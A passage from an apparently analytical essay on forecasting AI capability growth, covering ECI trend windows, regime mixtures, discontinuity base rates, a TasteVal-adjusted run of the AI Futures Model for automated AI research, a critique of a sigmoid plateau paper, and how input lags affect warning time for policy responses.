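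Some methods use the data to choose how long a window to estimate from. The method in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) keeps a long window unless its estimate differs from a shorter window's by more than a set threshold. In simulations for *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026), a selected window reduced the typical forecast error by at least 28% relative to the full sample when the series had a break or a smooth drift, and did about as well as the full sample when it had neither. However, 18 ECI records provide very little past performance for selecting a window.

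Pesaran and Pick avoid choosing a single estimation window by making a forecast from each of many windows and averaging the results. In one of their cases, a series of 100 observations shifts by one standard deviation ten observations before the end. Averaging lowers the expected squared error by about 0.3 times the noise variance, compared with using the full series. If there was no break, averaging raises the error by less than 0.01 times the noise variance. In their simulations, estimating the break date and discarding the older data did better than averaging when the shift was that large.

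The same procedure on the ECI records in Epoch AI's September 2026 data gives:

| Records in the fit | Slope (points a year) | Forecast for 3 September 2026 | Forecast for 3 September 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18, from March 2023 | 13.6 | 164.3 | 177.9 |
| 13 reasoning models, from September 2024 | 14.2 | 165.3 | 179.5 |
| Last 7, from October 2025 | 18.3 | 167.5 | 185.8 |
| Last 5, from December 2025 | 16.7 | 166.8 | 183.6 |
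| Average of the four | 15.7 | 166.0 | 181.7 |

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after Epoch AI downloaded these data, so the model provides a fair test of the forecasts. Epoch AI's page on Astra lists an ECI score of 167. Forecasts from the shorter windows came closer to that score, but this is little reason to prefer them, because the 90% interval Epoch AI had calculated for that date runs from 162.0 to 170.8 and the score comes from a later edition of the index.

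### 181, 194 or something between

If the record grows by 14 points a year from Astra's 167, it would reach 181 in September 2027. At 1.9 times that rate, or 26.6 points a year, it would reach about 194. METR estimated the 1.9 multiple for one developer, using that developer's own index, so applying it to the whole frontier is only an illustration.

The two rates give forecasts of 181 and 194. A forecaster who gives each rate a 50% chance gets an average of about 187. If outcomes scatter around each forecast with a standard deviation of three points, the chance of landing within two points of 187 is only about 7%, compared with 25% for 181 and 25% for 194.

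The general formulas for a mixture show where the uncertainty comes from. With probability $p$ for a regime that predicts $\mu_1$ and $1-p$ for one that predicts $\mu_2$,

$$\text{mean} = p\mu_1 + (1-p)\mu_2, \qquad \text{variance} = \sigma^2 + p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2.$$

In the example, the variance is $9 + 40 = 49$, and about four-fifths of it comes from not knowing which regime applies. Better benchmarks would reduce the 9, but most of the uncertainty would remain.

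The average is still useful because no other single number gives a smaller expected squared error. But most decisions depend on whether capability will pass some level. Suppose a company needs stronger security once the index reaches 190. If it looked only at the average forecast of 187, it might decide to wait, even though the mixture gives a 44% chance of passing 190 within the year. A forecaster should therefore report both regimes and their probabilities along with the average.

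The average also depends on whether it is taken over index gains or time horizons. If the time horizon doubles with every 5 ECI points, the slower rate multiplies it by 7 in a year and the faster rate by 40. The average of those factors is about 23, but averaging the two index gains gives a factor of 17.

METR's ratio for all developers together was 1.4, and that rate alone would take the record to about 187, a middle outcome. A forecaster who finds that rate plausible should add it as a third regime with its own probability, because averaging the two extreme cases doesn't show how likely a moderate one is.

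Forecasters should update their probabilities as new scores arrive. The slower rate predicts a record score of 174 by March 2027, and the faster rate predicts 180. A record of 174 at that point would be about nine times as likely under the slower rate, so a forecaster who started from even odds should raise the probability of the slower rate to about 90%.

An ordinary prediction interval is a poor substitute for this kind of mixture. Epoch AI's 90% interval for 1 January 2027, 166.2 to 176.4, allows for errors in the scores and scatter around the trend line, but assumes that the line continues. If the frontier had grown by 26.6 points a year since Astra's release, it would be at 175.7 on that date, still inside the interval.

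### Base rates and further breaks

Even odds are arbitrary, and the history of technology may offer better ones. *Discontinuous Progress in History* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, reports ten events that each advanced some measure by more than a century of progress at its earlier rate. One was the invention of nuclear weapons, which suddenly multiplied the explosive energy available per kilogram. The group looked for cases that seemed likely to contain jumps, so jumps must be rarer among technologies in general.

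*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) makes a related assumption called approximate continuity. Under this assumption, there will be no large jumps in general AI capability without similarly large increases in inputs such as compute and research effort.

The base rate is a good reason to give little weight to a sudden leap far beyond current models, but it is much less relevant to the choice between 181 and 194. Epoch AI's two trend lines were 4.7 points apart when reasoning models arrived, which is less than a year of progress even at the slower, earlier rate. A jump of that size would be far too small for AI Impacts' list, and a lasting change of slope involves no jump.

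Critics of the base-rate argument point to thresholds. Nuclear weapons rely on a chain reaction that sustains itself only above a critical mass, so physicists who studied smaller amounts of uranium saw no smaller explosions. AI research could have a similar threshold if better AI models speed up research enough to produce still better models at a growing rate. Approximate continuity allows for this because it concerns progress per unit of input, and AI systems that do research are themselves a rapidly growing input. The DeepMind researchers consider such an acceleration plausible, so their assumption of approximate continuity gives little reason to expect slow progress in calendar time.

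A long forecast also has to allow for breaks that haven't happened yet. Pesaran and Timmermann, like Pesaran and Pick, assume the trend holds between the last observation and the forecast date. In *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (2004), Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann drop that assumption and use the size and spacing of past breaks to simulate new ones. Their forecasts of US Treasury bill rates beat those from methods that ignored breaks, particularly at long horizons.

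The ECI record contains only one clear break in just over three years, which is little data for simulating future breaks. If breaks arrive at random, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of a new one in the coming year runs from 1% to 82%. A break also has a larger effect on longer forecasts. If the growth rate changes by 7 points a year halfway through the forecast period, the final score shifts by 3.5 points in a one-year forecast and 17.5 points in a five-year forecast.

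### TasteVal in the AI Futures Model

A break can matter even more in a forecasting model with feedback. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates how AI systems could take over AI research in three stages. They first automate coding. They then acquire research taste, the ability to set research directions, select experiments and learn from the results, until human researchers are no longer needed. Finally, they improve themselves.

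In that last stage, better taste yields more progress per experiment, but new ideas become harder to find. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh that difficulty, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before, even without more compute or better coding. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. The project defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as the best humans are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

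Jaffe and Sherburn put their TasteVal result into this model. They started from parameter values that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, had chosen in August 2026. With those values, research taste doubles about every 8 ECI points. They replaced that rate with TasteVal's trend since GPT-5.2, a doubling every 4.6 points, and ran 10,000 simulations.

| | Kokotajlo's parameters | With TasteVal's trend |
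|---|---|---|
| Taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of ASI | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| ASI before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

The probability of a singularity changes so much because a singularity occurs only if taste improves fast enough to pass a threshold. Taste did so in about half of the original simulations. If taste improves 1.7 times as fast per ECI point, most of the other simulations pass the threshold too.

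Jaffe and Sherburn describe these results as "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". The extrapolations assume that the recent trend continues throughout the period they cover, and that abilities TasteVal leaves out, such as choosing a worthwhile problem, improve at the same rate. They also assume that the trend carries over from tasks that run on a single processor and have quick, clear scores to the much larger and messier experiments at AI companies.

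They tested part of that last assumption by hiding the scoring method on four tasks. The compute multiplier of Claude Opus 5 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both fell by more than half, so the ratio between them, and therefore the growth rate, stayed about the same. This result supports the assumption, but two models and four tasks are weak evidence for such an important one.

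The uncertainty in the break is a bigger problem. The 95% interval for TasteVal's doubling runs from 3.1 to 8.8 ECI points, which includes the 8 that Kokotajlo was using, so the data can't rule out that the substitution should make no difference. If the same researchers had run their tests before December 2025, they would have used 15.7 points, which would have made a singularity less likely than in the original forecast.

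The structure of the model adds uncertainty that the simulations don't show. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt an earlier version in 2025, its median date for fully automated coding moved three to five years later, mostly because of the new equations. That shift is two to three times as large as TasteVal's effect on the date of ASI. The authors say that only some of the parameters come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on the speed of progress after automation, where research taste matters most, than on the dates before it.

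Jaffe and Sherburn also tried their trend in a second model, by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues, of when AI could sustain algorithmic progress on its own. With the trend included, progress became self-sustaining across most of the plausible range of one key parameter, but only if AI directs all the experiments. If a third of research spending still goes to human researchers, progress is self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. A forecaster therefore needs to know how far automation has gone as well as how fast taste improves.

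### The case for a plateau

All of these forecasts assume steady or faster growth. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* argues that METR's data fit a coming plateau at least as well. The argument relies on sigmoid functions of time, which look exponential at first and then level off.

The simplest version fits one sigmoid to the time horizons of 15 frontier models released up to November 2025. Its inflection point falls on 6 June 2025. The main version gives the horizon two components:

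$$h(t) = \gamma_1\,B(t)\,\bigl[1+\gamma_2 R(t)\bigr].$$

$B$ stands for the base model's abilities and $R$ for reasoning, with $R$ set to zero for models that don't have it. Each follows its own sigmoid, with estimated inflection points of 21 November 2024 for $B$ and 6 June 2026 for $R$.

Multiplying sigmoids explains how a series of temporary advances can resemble steady exponential growth. In the simplified form that the paper analyses, the growth rate of the product is

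$$\frac{d\ln f}{dt} = \sum_i \bigl[1-\sigma(t-t_i)\bigr],$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $t_i$ is the inflection point of technology $i$. Each term is close to 1 well before that technology's inflection point and close to 0 well after it. The growth rate is therefore roughly the number of technologies that haven't matured yet. With a fixed list of technologies it can only fall.

The paper compares the curves by their mean squared error on the data used to fit them:

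| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| One sigmoid | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both sigmoids | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 |

As the paper acknowledges, this comparison isn't fair, so it supports sigmoids less strongly than it appears to. METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, where a 10% error counts the same for every model. The table measures error in the horizon itself, so a 10% error on a 160-minute horizon counts about 1,000 times as much as one on a 5-minute horizon. Only the single sigmoid was fitted to minimise exactly this error. The bottom row also shows how much the fitting method matters, because a product of two exponentials can reproduce METR's curve as a special case, yet its error is eight times as large.

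Later models give a better test of the single sigmoid. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the single sigmoid's inflection point with a horizon of 138 minutes, which implies a ceiling of at most about four and a half hours. On METR's newer tasks, GPT-5's horizon is 214 minutes, so the ceiling would be about seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours, above both ceilings, in February 2026, the month the paper appeared.

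The two-component model does only slightly better. Its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. With METR's original doubling time of seven months, GPT-5's horizon would reach seven to eleven hours by July 2026, depending on the set of tasks. Opus 4.6 had already passed that in February, so both curves were too low before they separated.

METR's data can't show what happened after July. In its May 2026 update of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. A real plateau at that level would look the same in the data as the test reaching its limit.

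The ECI has less of this problem. Astra's score of 167 in September is 4.5 points above the June record, which corresponds to almost one doubling of the time horizon. This is some evidence against a plateau in the summer of 2026, although it comes from a single model and the two scores are from different editions.

The paper's dates have therefore held up badly, but its underlying idea has survived. Its stated aim was to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and a third breakthrough could have arrived in time to hide the levelling off of reasoning. A forecaster who accepts that possibility should add a plateau regime to the mixture. Its probability depends on how likely the next breakthrough seems, and the time series contains almost no information about that.

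### How much warning a lag leaves

A lag between inputs and capability delays both slowdowns and speedups in capability growth. If compute growth slows today and capability follows 12 months later, the index will still gain about 14 points over the coming year. A government that slowed compute growth would therefore have to plan for models a year more advanced than today's.

When inputs speed up, the lag provides warning only to people who are watching the inputs. An analyst who tracks only capability has to wait out both the lag and the detection delay. If inputs change at time 0, capability reaches a dangerous level at time $H$, the lag is $L$ and the detection delay is $D$, then the time left for a response is

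$$H - L - D.$$

Suppose the dangerous level is 190 on the ECI and the index is now at 167. Compute growth rises today, and 12 months later the index speeds up from 14 to 26.6 points a year. It reaches 181 at month 12 and 190 at month 16. A cumulative-sum monitor takes about three and a half months to detect an acceleration of roughly this size, so its alarm goes off about two weeks before the index reaches 190. An analyst who tracked compute and took six months to notice the rise in compute growth would have ten months to respond.

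That advantage disappears if the acceleration has another cause, as METR concluded it did in Anthropic's case. Outsiders in that case also waited about 13 months after the change for METR to publish its estimate, much longer than a monitor's detection delay.

The response can also affect capabilities with a lag. In the example, a compute limit that took effect at the alarm would not start to slow the index until around month 28, a year after the index passed 190. Restrictions on releasing or using a model work immediately, so they are the more realistic response to a warning from capability data. Compute limits have to be based on a forecast and imposed before the capability series shows any change.
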